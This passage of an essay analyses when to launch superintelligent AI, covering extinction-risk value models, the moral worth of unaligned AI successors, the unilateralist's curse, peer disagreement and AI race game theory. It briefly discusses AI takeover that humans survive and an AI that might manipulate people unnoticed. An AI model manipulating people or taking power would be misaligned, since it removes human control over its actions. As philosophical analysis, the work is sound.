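In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

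(1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + (1 − *r*)³*v* + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it saves is shorter on average.

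A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*. If every century carries a 10% risk, this is ten years' worth of value, compared with Bostrom's ten million. In the five-year example, the two-point cut would gain twenty years' worth and the delay would lose at most five. The long-future researcher should still wait, but the gain is now about four times the loss instead of four million times, and the years that existing people lose are no longer negligible in comparison.

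Thorstad tries several ways of making risk reduction more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, then at a risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half a century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about the same. What helps is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Here is the value, in centuries like this one, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

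| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so neatly, though some people hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Uniting everyone would change far too little to explain the fall in risk needed. India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so their governments would have less than seven times as many people to protect.

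Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have less use for extra consumption and more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under one authority that can manage every other risk. That possibility matters most for the AI transition, and many people who worry about AI expect something like it. So his argument doesn't refute the long-future researcher, but it does show that extreme caution depends on optimism about what a successful launch would do. Someone who thinks humanity will face one deadly technology after another should give up much less for a slightly safer launch.

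### If AI successors have lives worth living

The five-year example also assumes that nothing of value follows a failed launch. Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) and in his later forum essay on the standard case for delay. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth with no civilisation, but a hostile AI would probably build its own, and if its members had good lives, an impartial utilitarian would have to count them.

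Let *a* be the value of a future run by such AIs as a fraction of *V*. The benefit of the two-point cut is then

0.02 × (1 − *a*) × *V*.

If *a* is 0, this gives the earlier result. If *a* is 1, safety research is worth nothing to the long-future researcher, and he only loses time by waiting. *a* could even be above 1. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) discusses the possibility of AIs with superhuman moral status, whose claim to scarce resources might outweigh ours.

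But a utilitarian has reason to rush only if *a* is, on average, extremely close to 1 or above it. Even if *a* were 0.99, the cut would be worth 0.0002*V*, about 40,000 times the value lost to a five-year delay.

Barnett doesn't claim to know that it is, only that nobody has shown it to be lower. A critic replied that with so much at stake, even a small chance of avoiding a terrible future justifies some delay. Barnett answered that one could equally say delay might entrench human values worse than those the AIs would have had. He also thought it unwise to change course whenever the evidence moved from 49% to 51%, and preferred to decide by what would happen to people alive today. That is a sensible way to handle very weak evidence, but it departs from the rule of maximising expected value, under which people should act on a small advantage when everything else is equal.

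Two questions largely determine *a*. One is whether the AIs would be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably would be, because octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately and most leading theories explain consciousness in terms of how a mind processes information. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy making them. A critic replied that it is an open question whether acting like an agent with goals gives a system preferences that matter morally.

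Consciousness might also not be enough. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) distinguishes it from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. But according to the paper, many conscious AI agents would likely be sentient, since agents tend to evaluate what they do and what happens to them.

The other question is what the AIs would create. Barnett points out that few humans are utilitarians, and that most would probably spend their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that learn from human writing might share many of our moral ideas and care at least as much as we do about happiness in general. Christiano was less hopeful in an earlier essay. He thought comparing AIs to corporations was as realistic as comparing them to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of its version of profit.

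One commenter thought that most of the value would come from people who deliberately try to create it, even if there are few of them. Another gave a toy example in which humans hold a thousand of a million possible sets of values, yours included. If humans share resources equally, your values get a thousandth of the future. If an AI's values are instead drawn at random from the million, yours get only a millionth in expectation. Barnett objected that future generations of humans will also have different values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The commenter replied that he still has much more in common with future humans than with an AI. That seems right if the AI's training leads to strange goals, but Barnett expects the training to make it more like us.

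A better argument for caution is the earlier one about keeping options open, since humans who stay in control can still create AI successors later. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, but only after thorough testing and once the AIs have proved aligned and coherent. So even someone who would welcome such successors can favour waiting. There is also reason to worry about an AI takeover that humans survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that it would leave them without power and probably make the future much worse.

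Barnett concludes that most people who want delay rely on a preference for the human species, which isn't a utilitarian reason. Some of his critics cheerfully accepted this. One said that he values human civilisation and would choose it over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. *Eigenism* (2026) treats the prospect of replacing humanity with cheaper and more contented digital minds as an objection to adding up welfare at all.

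Barnett argues that people care less about the species than they think, and he illustrates this with a choice. Everyone alive could have a hundred years in utopia and then die painlessly, leaving the world to sentient aliens. Or everyone could have two hellish years and a painful death, after which a new set of humans would replace them. He expects most people to choose the utopia. They probably would, but people who wouldn't sacrifice that much to preserve the species might still refuse to risk its survival to get new medicines five years sooner.

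### When preventing suffering comes first

Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. On the strictest version of this view, only suffering counts, so no universe is better than an empty one. Someone who holds the strictest version can still object to a launch that kills everyone, because the deaths might be terrifying or the AI might create suffering afterwards. But they wouldn't count the absence of future happy people as a loss.

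Suppose she scores extinction at 0, a mostly happy future with a little suffering at −1, and a future full of tortured digital minds at −1,000. She compares two launches:

| | Mostly happy future | Extinction | Future full of torture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% | 9% | 1% | −10.9 |
| Launch after five years | 92% | 6% | 2% | −20.9 |

The later launch is less likely to kill everyone and more likely to lead to a good future, but she prefers the earlier one because it has half the chance of torture. These numbers are invented, but they show that, unlike the long-future researcher, she needs a forecast that separates the risk of extinction from the risk of enormous suffering. Safety research that almost works could be bad by her standards, for instance if it produced an AI that keeps people alive in misery.

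A milder version gives suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. If a future contains a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, at equal intensity, it is worth having unless suffering counts more than a hundred times as much as happiness. Most people who give priority to suffering could still want humanity to survive if they expected the future to contain enough happiness relative to suffering. They might doubt this because of factory farming, or because settlers could spread wild animal suffering to other planets.

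Concern about suffering can also justify a longer delay than the long-future researcher would choose. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears an explosion of suffering in machines, for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that might create artificial consciousness. Better control over AI wouldn't settle that worry. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if developers create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to protect humanity from those systems without mistreating them.

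### Uncertainty about which view is right

A person who is unsure about all this might hope to average the views and get a single limit on risk. Imagine a minister who has to decide on the launch in the five-year example. She thinks there is a 90% chance that only existing people count and a 10% chance that future people count fully. There are several reasonable ways for her to decide:

- She could act on the view she thinks most likely and launch now.
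- She could measure both views in years of life. If the future might contain 10^32 of them, she should wait, and a far smaller chance than 10% would be enough to make her do so.
- She could give each view a scale from 0 to 1. For existing people, 1 would mean that everyone gets the full 1,400 years. For future people, it would mean that the long future is certain. Waiting then costs about 0.011 on the first scale and gains 0.02 on the second. She should launch now unless she gives the impersonal view a chance of more than about 35%.

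The methods disagree because they compare the stakes differently. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare the value one moral theory gives to years of an existing person's life with the value another gives to a possible person's whole existence, and better forecasts of AI wouldn't provide one. Bostrom was similarly cautious in 2003 about views that combine utilitarianism with other principles. He said that whether they support putting safety first depends on the principles.

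If the stakes of different moral views are measured on a common scale, the view with the largest stakes determines the decision, as with Dai's doubts about utilitarianism. Even a 1% chance that only suffering matters could outweigh everything else. Separate scales avoid this, but someone who thinks the future really does matter trillions of times more will object that they ignore the most important fact.

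In the moral parliament that Bostrom mentions, delegates for different moral views would bargain. Delegates for future people would have only a tenth of the votes, but they could propose a moral trade, such as faster medical AI in exchange for the five-year wait. The wait reduces existing people's expected years by only about 1%, so the other delegates might accept if the new medicines saved enough lives in the meantime. If the parliament voted only on the launch date, the delegates for future people would have nothing to offer and would probably lose.

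## What disagreement tells an actor about its own plan

Someone who knows her own values can still be wrong about the facts. Suppose the present-focused researcher runs one of ten laboratories that could each launch a superintelligent system today. The heads of the other nine share her values and have seen the same test results. She thinks a launch would do more good than harm, and they all think the opposite. Their disagreement may give her a reason not to launch, even though they can't prevent her from doing so.

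### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose the launch really would be harmful, and each laboratory head has a probability *q* of mistakenly judging it good. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all *N* of them judge it correctly is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is 5%, the danger grows quickly with the number of actors:

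| Actors able to launch | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, even if none of them is selfish or biased. In the example, each laboratory head is right 95% of the time, but the group of ten still launches 40% of the time.

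The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder wins but has often overestimated the item's value. More bidders tend to make the average estimate more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate. Similarly, many landowners in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. One of them, Thomas Austin, released some in 1859 because he expected a few rabbits to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

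Bostrom and colleagues explain *q* by treating each actor's estimate as the true value of the step plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of thinking the step is good, and with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. If the true value is −3, that chance is only about 1% even with ten actors. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is small compared with the actors' uncertainty. Uncertainty about advanced AI is so large that even a disastrous launch might look good to at least one actor.

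The laboratories' mistakes may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful launch will be closer to 5% than to 40%. But their agreement will also be weaker evidence.

### Ways of holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who care about the common good. They say such people should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group would no longer take too many harmful steps if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

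One option is to share data and arguments before anyone acts. This removes some mistakes, but people often still disagree after a full briefing. Sharing can also be the dangerous step itself, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a way to make a virus airborne.

Each actor can also adjust her own estimate. The researcher's choice makes a difference only if the other nine hold back, so she should ask how good the launch is likely to be given that she is the most optimistic of ten. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids for the same reason. In the paper's worked example, steps are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as people's errors do. A lone actor should go ahead if her estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The adjustment requires no communication, but the actors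 have to know how many others there are and how reliable everyone is. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage it.

The third way is to keep your opinion but let a rule decide what you do, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting only the tallest person decide would cut the risk in the ten-laboratory example from 40% to 5%. A majority vote can cut it much further. If five actors are each wrong 5% of the time, a harmful step goes ahead about 23% of the time when any of them can act alone, but only about 0.1% of the time when it needs a majority. If a real vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and go ahead only if she thinks she would win.

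People can also follow existing laws, or stop until they have agreed on new rules. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the work. National laws are less useful when any country can act alone, because the most optimistic country then decides for all of them.

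It isn't obvious who should vote. If only those able to launch take part, the vote leaves out everyone who considered building such a system and decided against it. That probably matters for AI, since a vote among leading laboratories would mostly include people who thought the technology was worth building. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for including everyone the launch would affect. But outsiders may lack important information, and it seems unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

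### When one actor can block a good step

The same problem arises when a step needs everyone's consent. Suppose a launch would be good, but any of ten governments can veto it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

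Under the principle of conformity, a government with a veto should hesitate to use it alone, just as a laboratory should hesitate to launch alone, so the principle is not a general argument for caution. A moratorium on AI will tend to end too soon if any member can end it by leaving, and to last too long if ending it requires unanimous agreement.

### Has acting alone mostly done good?

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record supports acting alone. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing in hospitals. The post argues that most people who want to defy a group already have to overcome loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, so they have little need for another reason to conform. The 2017 blog post *Is Instinctive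 Conformism an Actually Rational?* similarly suggests that people may already conform enough to cancel out the curse.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, admitted that their principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. They had several replies:

- People may remember the successes better than the failures.
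- Acting alone may have helped because people were too deferential to authority. If they still are, removing the curse alone could make things worse.
- Humanity may have been lucky. Many separate acts of defiance amounted to one large bet on science, and a bet can pay off even if it was unwise.

History also can't contain an example of someone acting alone and killing everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. A commenter on the forum post thought acting alone could be good up to a point and then suddenly stop being good, and that technology was now reaching that point. Another replied that people in every age could say the same.

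Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on for development, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong expected future AI to belong in all three groups. On his account, a laboratory doesn't need its rivals' approval for every experiment, but it needs to be much more careful about an irreversible launch.

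People who never question the group also make its agreement less informative. If nine laboratory heads got their opinion from one adviser, the researcher has learned little more than what the adviser thinks. One commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming their own views but using many people's views when they make important decisions.

### When the actors want different things

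In the model, the actors share one set of values and differ only in their estimates. When this is true of real actors, another actor's refusal is good evidence that you have made a mistake.

Suppose the researcher initially thinks a launch is equally likely to be good or bad by her standards. She and two colleagues each judge such questions correctly 80% of the time, independently. She judges the launch good, which raises her probability that it is good to 80%, and then learns that both colleagues oppose it.

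| Why her colleagues refuse | Her probability that the launch is good |
|---|---|
| They share her values and judge it bad | 20% |
| Their values make them refuse 80% of bad launches and 60% of good ones | 69% |
| They would refuse any launch | 80% |

"Good" and "bad" here mean good and bad by her standards. The more her colleagues' refusal depends on values she doesn't share, the less she can learn from it about the facts.

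In the earlier example, launching now carries a 10% risk and waiting five years cuts it to 8%. The present-focused researcher would wait only if that brought the risk below about 6.9%. If someone who shares her values wants to wait, that person probably thinks five years of research would bring the risk below that level, so she should check her forecast. The long-future researcher would wait for almost any reduction in risk, so she learns little from his objection to launching now. She would learn much more if he wanted to launch now, because he would have to think that waiting would achieve almost nothing or that other dangers made delay too risky.

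Even actors who make no mistakes can reach very different decisions depending on who has the power to act. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on decisions in organisations, considers people who face the same bet but have different attitudes to risk. In one example, a group that needs everyone's agreement accepts the bet only if the chance of winning is at least 73%. If any one member can accept for the group, an 11% chance is enough. Better information won't remove this difference, because nobody has misjudged the odds.

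A refusal based on different values can still matter morally. The people who refuse may not want to take the risk, and showing that the researcher's forecast is right doesn't answer that objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* mentions "public reason", roughly the idea that governments should justify their actions by reasons that citizens with different moral views can accept. On this view, disagreement can limit what an actor may impose on others even if it gives the actor no reason to doubt its own values.

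The researcher could also let someone with different values make some decisions for her. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over every possible decision is very demanding, because she would have to agree with the other person's preferences once she knew what that person believed and wanted. She can accept larger differences if she hands over only some decisions. For example, she might trust the long-future researcher to judge whether a system has passed a safety test, but not to choose the launch date.

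### When equally reliable people disagree about facts

Philosophers have studied a simpler case in which one person disagrees with an "epistemic peer", someone equally likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic in the past, who calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people think each friend should become less confident in their answer.

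On the conciliatory view, peers who disagree should move their opinions closer together. In its equal-weight version, if one peer is 70% confident that a launch is safe and the other is 30% confident, both should move to 50% unless they have other evidence. Neither may dismiss the other merely because they disagree, just as you can't assume your own thermometer is right when an equally reliable one shows a different temperature.

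On the steadfast view, you can reasonably keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen suggests that you may have an insight you can't fully communicate. Richard Feldman replies that your peer may have one too. Thomas Kelly also defends the steadfast view, arguing that if a peer's opinion rests on evidence you have already considered, treating the opinion as further evidence counts the same evidence twice. But if you might have misread the evidence, a second reading by someone equally careful still seems useful.

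The debate is still open. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin tries to defend the conciliatory view, though he notes that critics have already written its "obituary".

Even if the researcher becomes completely unsure whether a launch would be good, she still has to decide what to do. A doctor who can't choose between surgery and medication is in effect choosing not to operate while she thinks about it. An evenly divided laboratory will also tend to wait, and people will die of disease and old age in the meantime. Conciliation determines how confident the people in charge should be, but whether doubt is a good enough reason to wait depends on their values.

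### When equally reliable people disagree about values

The conciliatory view is that people should become less confident whenever a peer disagrees. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, thinks this would have much milder consequences than leaving people with hardly any moral beliefs. One reason is that many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters murder.

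Vavova's other reason is that a person with very different values may not count as a peer. Disagreement alone doesn't show that someone is unreliable, so you have to set aside the disputed question and your reasons for your answer, and see whether anything else suggests that she is equally likely to be right. Vavova compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. Ann's disagreement should trouble you most, because you have good grounds to trust her judgment. Clarisse disagrees with you about so much that you have almost nothing left by which to judge her reliability.

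Nathan King objects that you should lose confidence even if you don't know which of you is more reliable. Vavova replies that this would force you to doubt everything when you met someone who disagreed with you about everything. But her own rule also has the strange result that a critic with very different values gives you less reason to doubt yourself than a friend who agrees with you about almost everything.

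The two researchers are more like you and Ann, since they disagree about little except whether possible future people count. Suppose she is 90% confident that only existing people count and he is 10% confident. If they treat each other as peers and have no other evidence, both should move to 50%. In the five-year example, when each view has its own scale from 0 to 1, waiting is better if the chance that future people count fully is above about 35%. Both should therefore wait, which changes her plan but not his, even though their confidence shifted by the same amount.

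It may be hard to tell who is a peer in ethics. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, points out that we often don't know what another person counts as evidence about a moral question. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) adds that if disagreement can make us less confident, agreement should make us more confident. The researchers might disagree about how bad extinction would be but still become surer that it would be terrible, since they agree on that.

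The researchers can be mistaken about ethics in this way only if ethical questions have correct answers. Even if they don't, a person may not know what she would want after thinking carefully. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues formally that people do better, individually and together, if they treat their values as provisional and refine them before trying to maximise anything. The present-focused researcher might realise while arguing that she wants humanity to continue after she dies. But this reasoning works only if reflection helps people discover what they value instead of just changing it.

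### Acting on your own theory of morality

In 2025 Wei Dai applied a similar argument to metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be objectively true. His essay *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* borrows from "don't roll your own crypto", the advice to programmers not to use encryption methods they have invented themselves.

When Dai was an intern at a software company, his boss asked him to break a random-number generator that someone in another department had designed. Dai had no experience at this but soon found a way to predict the generator's output. Cryptographers learn from such cases how easily people become overconfident. Philosophers rarely get such clear proof of a mistake, because they can accept the strange consequences of a theory they like. People hold strong philosophical views that can't all be true, so Dai thinks most of them should be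 less confident.

Dai is fine with people inventing theories, but he objects to using one in a way that could have major consequences, or building an important system that depends on it, before it has been widely reviewed and accepted. For example, an AI designed to follow human values could fail to pursue what matters if there are objective moral truths, and one designed to find such truths could be disastrous if there are none. Dai thinks many AI researchers build in such assumptions without noticing.

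One reader objected that programmers can use well-tested encryption, but no well-tested metaethics exists. Dai answered that the comparison is about overconfidence. He suggested looking for designs that would have acceptable results under every plausible theory, or for a breakthrough in how to do philosophy. If neither is possible, he said, researchers should say so to company leaders and officials and support a pause in AI development.

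Another reader thought you could sometimes settle a dispute by asking where each side's intuitions come from. If people believe in objective morality because their society rewards strong moral opinions, perhaps you should discount that belief. But your opponents can explain away your intuitions too. Someone else predicted that people who followed Dai's advice would go along with those around them. Dai's distinction between thinking up a theory and acting on it partly addresses this worry, but people who never expect to act on their own ideas may stop developing them.

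The hardest objection to answer is that established views may be no better. Many people learned their ethics as children, and sometimes they have to act before anyone can do more research. A programmer who can't find a safe encryption method can usually delay the product. But pausing AI development also delays possible cures, so supporting a pause means taking a position on how much existing people count compared with future people. Dai's argument is a good reason not to build one moral theory permanently into a powerful AI, but it doesn't show how long to wait before launching such an AI.

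### Holding back even when you are confident

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a broader case for restraint in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He is writing about how to design superintelligent AI, but his main argument also applies to people. He argues that ordinary consequentialism, on which everyone should bring about the best outcome they can, makes each person "a decider for the world". If 99% of people prefer one outcome, but one person thinks another is better and can bring it about, that person gets to decide for everyone. This is a problem even if nobody has misjudged the facts.

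Schwitzgebel thinks an agent should often refrain from doing what it considers best if the action would be disruptive. Instead, it should take a small step, see how others react, wait and reassess. It should also seek other people's support without manipulating them. An agent more intelligent than everyone else still needs humility. A professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can still admit that one of them might be right about a passage.

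Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the world's natural patterns and rarely interfering with them. A reader worried that an AI with this outlook might care more about preserving natural beauty than about the opinions of less powerful beings like us, or might manipulate us without our noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Restraint is therefore a poor substitute for listening to the people a decision affects.

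Small steps are useful when early ones reveal the danger of later ones. A laboratory can release a weak system before a strong one, but if the risk appears only above a certain level of ability, releasing the weak one may not reveal it. In that case the laboratory can still ask others for support, though those with different values may agree only if they get something in return.

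## Competition and agreement between actors with different values

Suppose three laboratories agree completely about the danger of launching a superintelligent system. The chance that a launch kills everyone is 20% today and falls by two percentage points a year. The laboratories differ only in how much risk they accept:

| Laboratory | Acceptable risk | Would launch after |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 15% | 2.5 years |
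| Moderate | 5% | 7.5 years |
| Careful | 1% | 9.5 years |

The bold laboratory launches first, so everyone faces a 15% risk, including people at the careful laboratory who wanted 1%. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, nobody has misjudged the danger. The most risk-tolerant actor sets the launch date because the risk becomes acceptable to it first.

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can show how actors end up with a risk that none of them wants, and which agreements would leave them all better off. Its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions about what the actors want and know.

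### When a cautious actor's restraint matters

The launch still happens after 2.5 years if the careful laboratory closes down or persuades the moderate laboratory to accept only a 1% risk. But if it persuades the bold laboratory to accept only a 5% risk, the launch comes five years later and the risk falls by ten points.

The careful laboratory's restraint matters if it is ahead. If its rivals need four more years to build a system and it doesn't launch today, the risk falls from 20% to 12% before the bold laboratory can act. Restraint also matters if others follow it, which is the idea behind developers' promises to pause if their rivals do. A cautious actor can sometimes slow the others too. If a government delayed the bold laboratory's launch from 2.5 years to 5.5 by withholding chips, the risk would fall to 9%.

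Safety research can help less than one might expect. Suppose the careful laboratory publishes a discovery that makes the risk fall by three points a year instead of two. The bold laboratory still launches when the risk reaches 15%, which now happens after 20 months instead of 30. People get the benefits sooner, but the launch is no safer.

### Why safer methods can encourage a gamble

The forum post on deployment risk that found that a few percent risk could be a rational gamble for humanity also explains why risk limits differ so much. Like Binder's model, it weighs a falling launch risk against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional rise in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the risk from other causes.

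Selfish actors accept more launch risk because waiting is more dangerous for them. Suppose the launch risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity should launch when the launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1%, which would raise its limit to about 9%. The limit is higher still, at 19%, in Bostrom's model for an average person who cares only about her own survival.

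The post warns that publishing a safety technique can therefore backfire. Suppose launching carries a 12% risk, so the frightened government is still waiting. A new technique cuts the risk to 8%, and the government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

This doesn't show that the technique made things worse, because without it the government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9%. Publishing did harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government during those three years. The model also treats all successful launches as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, so it can't be used to work out how much an actor should risk to keep a rival from winning.

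### How a race wears away safety

Laboratories usually care who launches first. Suppose the careful laboratory knows the bold one will launch in 2.5 years at a 15% risk. The careful laboratory can no longer have the 1% risk it wanted, and if somebody is going to launch at 15%, it would rather have its own values shape the result. So it plans to launch a day earlier. The bold laboratory finds out and plans to launch the day before that. If neither can trust the other to stop, both may end up ready to launch today at a 20% risk, which is higher than either would have chosen alone.

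*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works instead of causing a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can get ahead by taking risks.

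Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

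- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With two teams, total enmity and a *µ* of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

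If every team can see every other team's skill, the most skilled one always wins, but it has to cut its safety enough to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in skill. The runner-up could overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2 ÷ *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the runner-up would mind losing to the leader. With total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 it can stay at 0.4, and with an enmity of 0.2 it can be completely safe.

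The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. So does ignorance of their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is unskilled cuts back on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close does the same to stay ahead. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were almost completely ignorant of these capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results for their models, so they know much more about one another.

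Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. If *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. In the model, teams can't stop, safety doesn't improve with time, and every team has the same level of enmity and knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. The result most likely to hold outside the model is that teams take fewer risks when losing matters less to them.

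### What enmity depends on

Enmity is how much less an actor values the success of other people's plans than that of its own. An actor with an enmity of 0.3 values a rival's successful plan 70% as much as its own.

The long-future researcher thought other people's resources would be worth at most 0.0005 per unit even if their plans went well, compared with 1 for his own. If winning means controlling all the resources, his enmity is at least 0.9995. The present-focused researcher mainly wants living people to be cured of disease and old age. If a rival's AI would cure them too, her enmity is close to 0. He therefore has far more reason than she does to hurry in a race, even though he would wait decades longer than she would without rivals.

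In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander gives a reason for low enmity even towards authoritarian rulers. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. This might reassure someone who wants people to be left in peace, but not someone with linear values, who also cares what the ruler does with other galaxies. A ruler might also be cruel for reasons other than fear.

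*AI as a Trojan horse race* argues that people building AI as fast as they can may be wrong to think they are in a race, because going fast may not serve even their selfish interests. In a small game that shows when this could be true, two teams have total enmity towards each other. If both go slowly, the risk is 10% and each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins, and the other gets nothing it values.

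| | Moderate danger | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if one team hurries | 30% | 60% |
| Risk if both hurry | 50% | 70% |
| Value to each if both go slowly | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value to a team that hurries alone | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Value to each if both hurry | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When the danger is moderate, each team does better by hurrying no matter what the other does, so both hurry and both end up worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is severe, a team should hurry only if it expects its rival to. Even bitter enemies can then both go slowly without enforcement, as long as each believes the other understands the danger.

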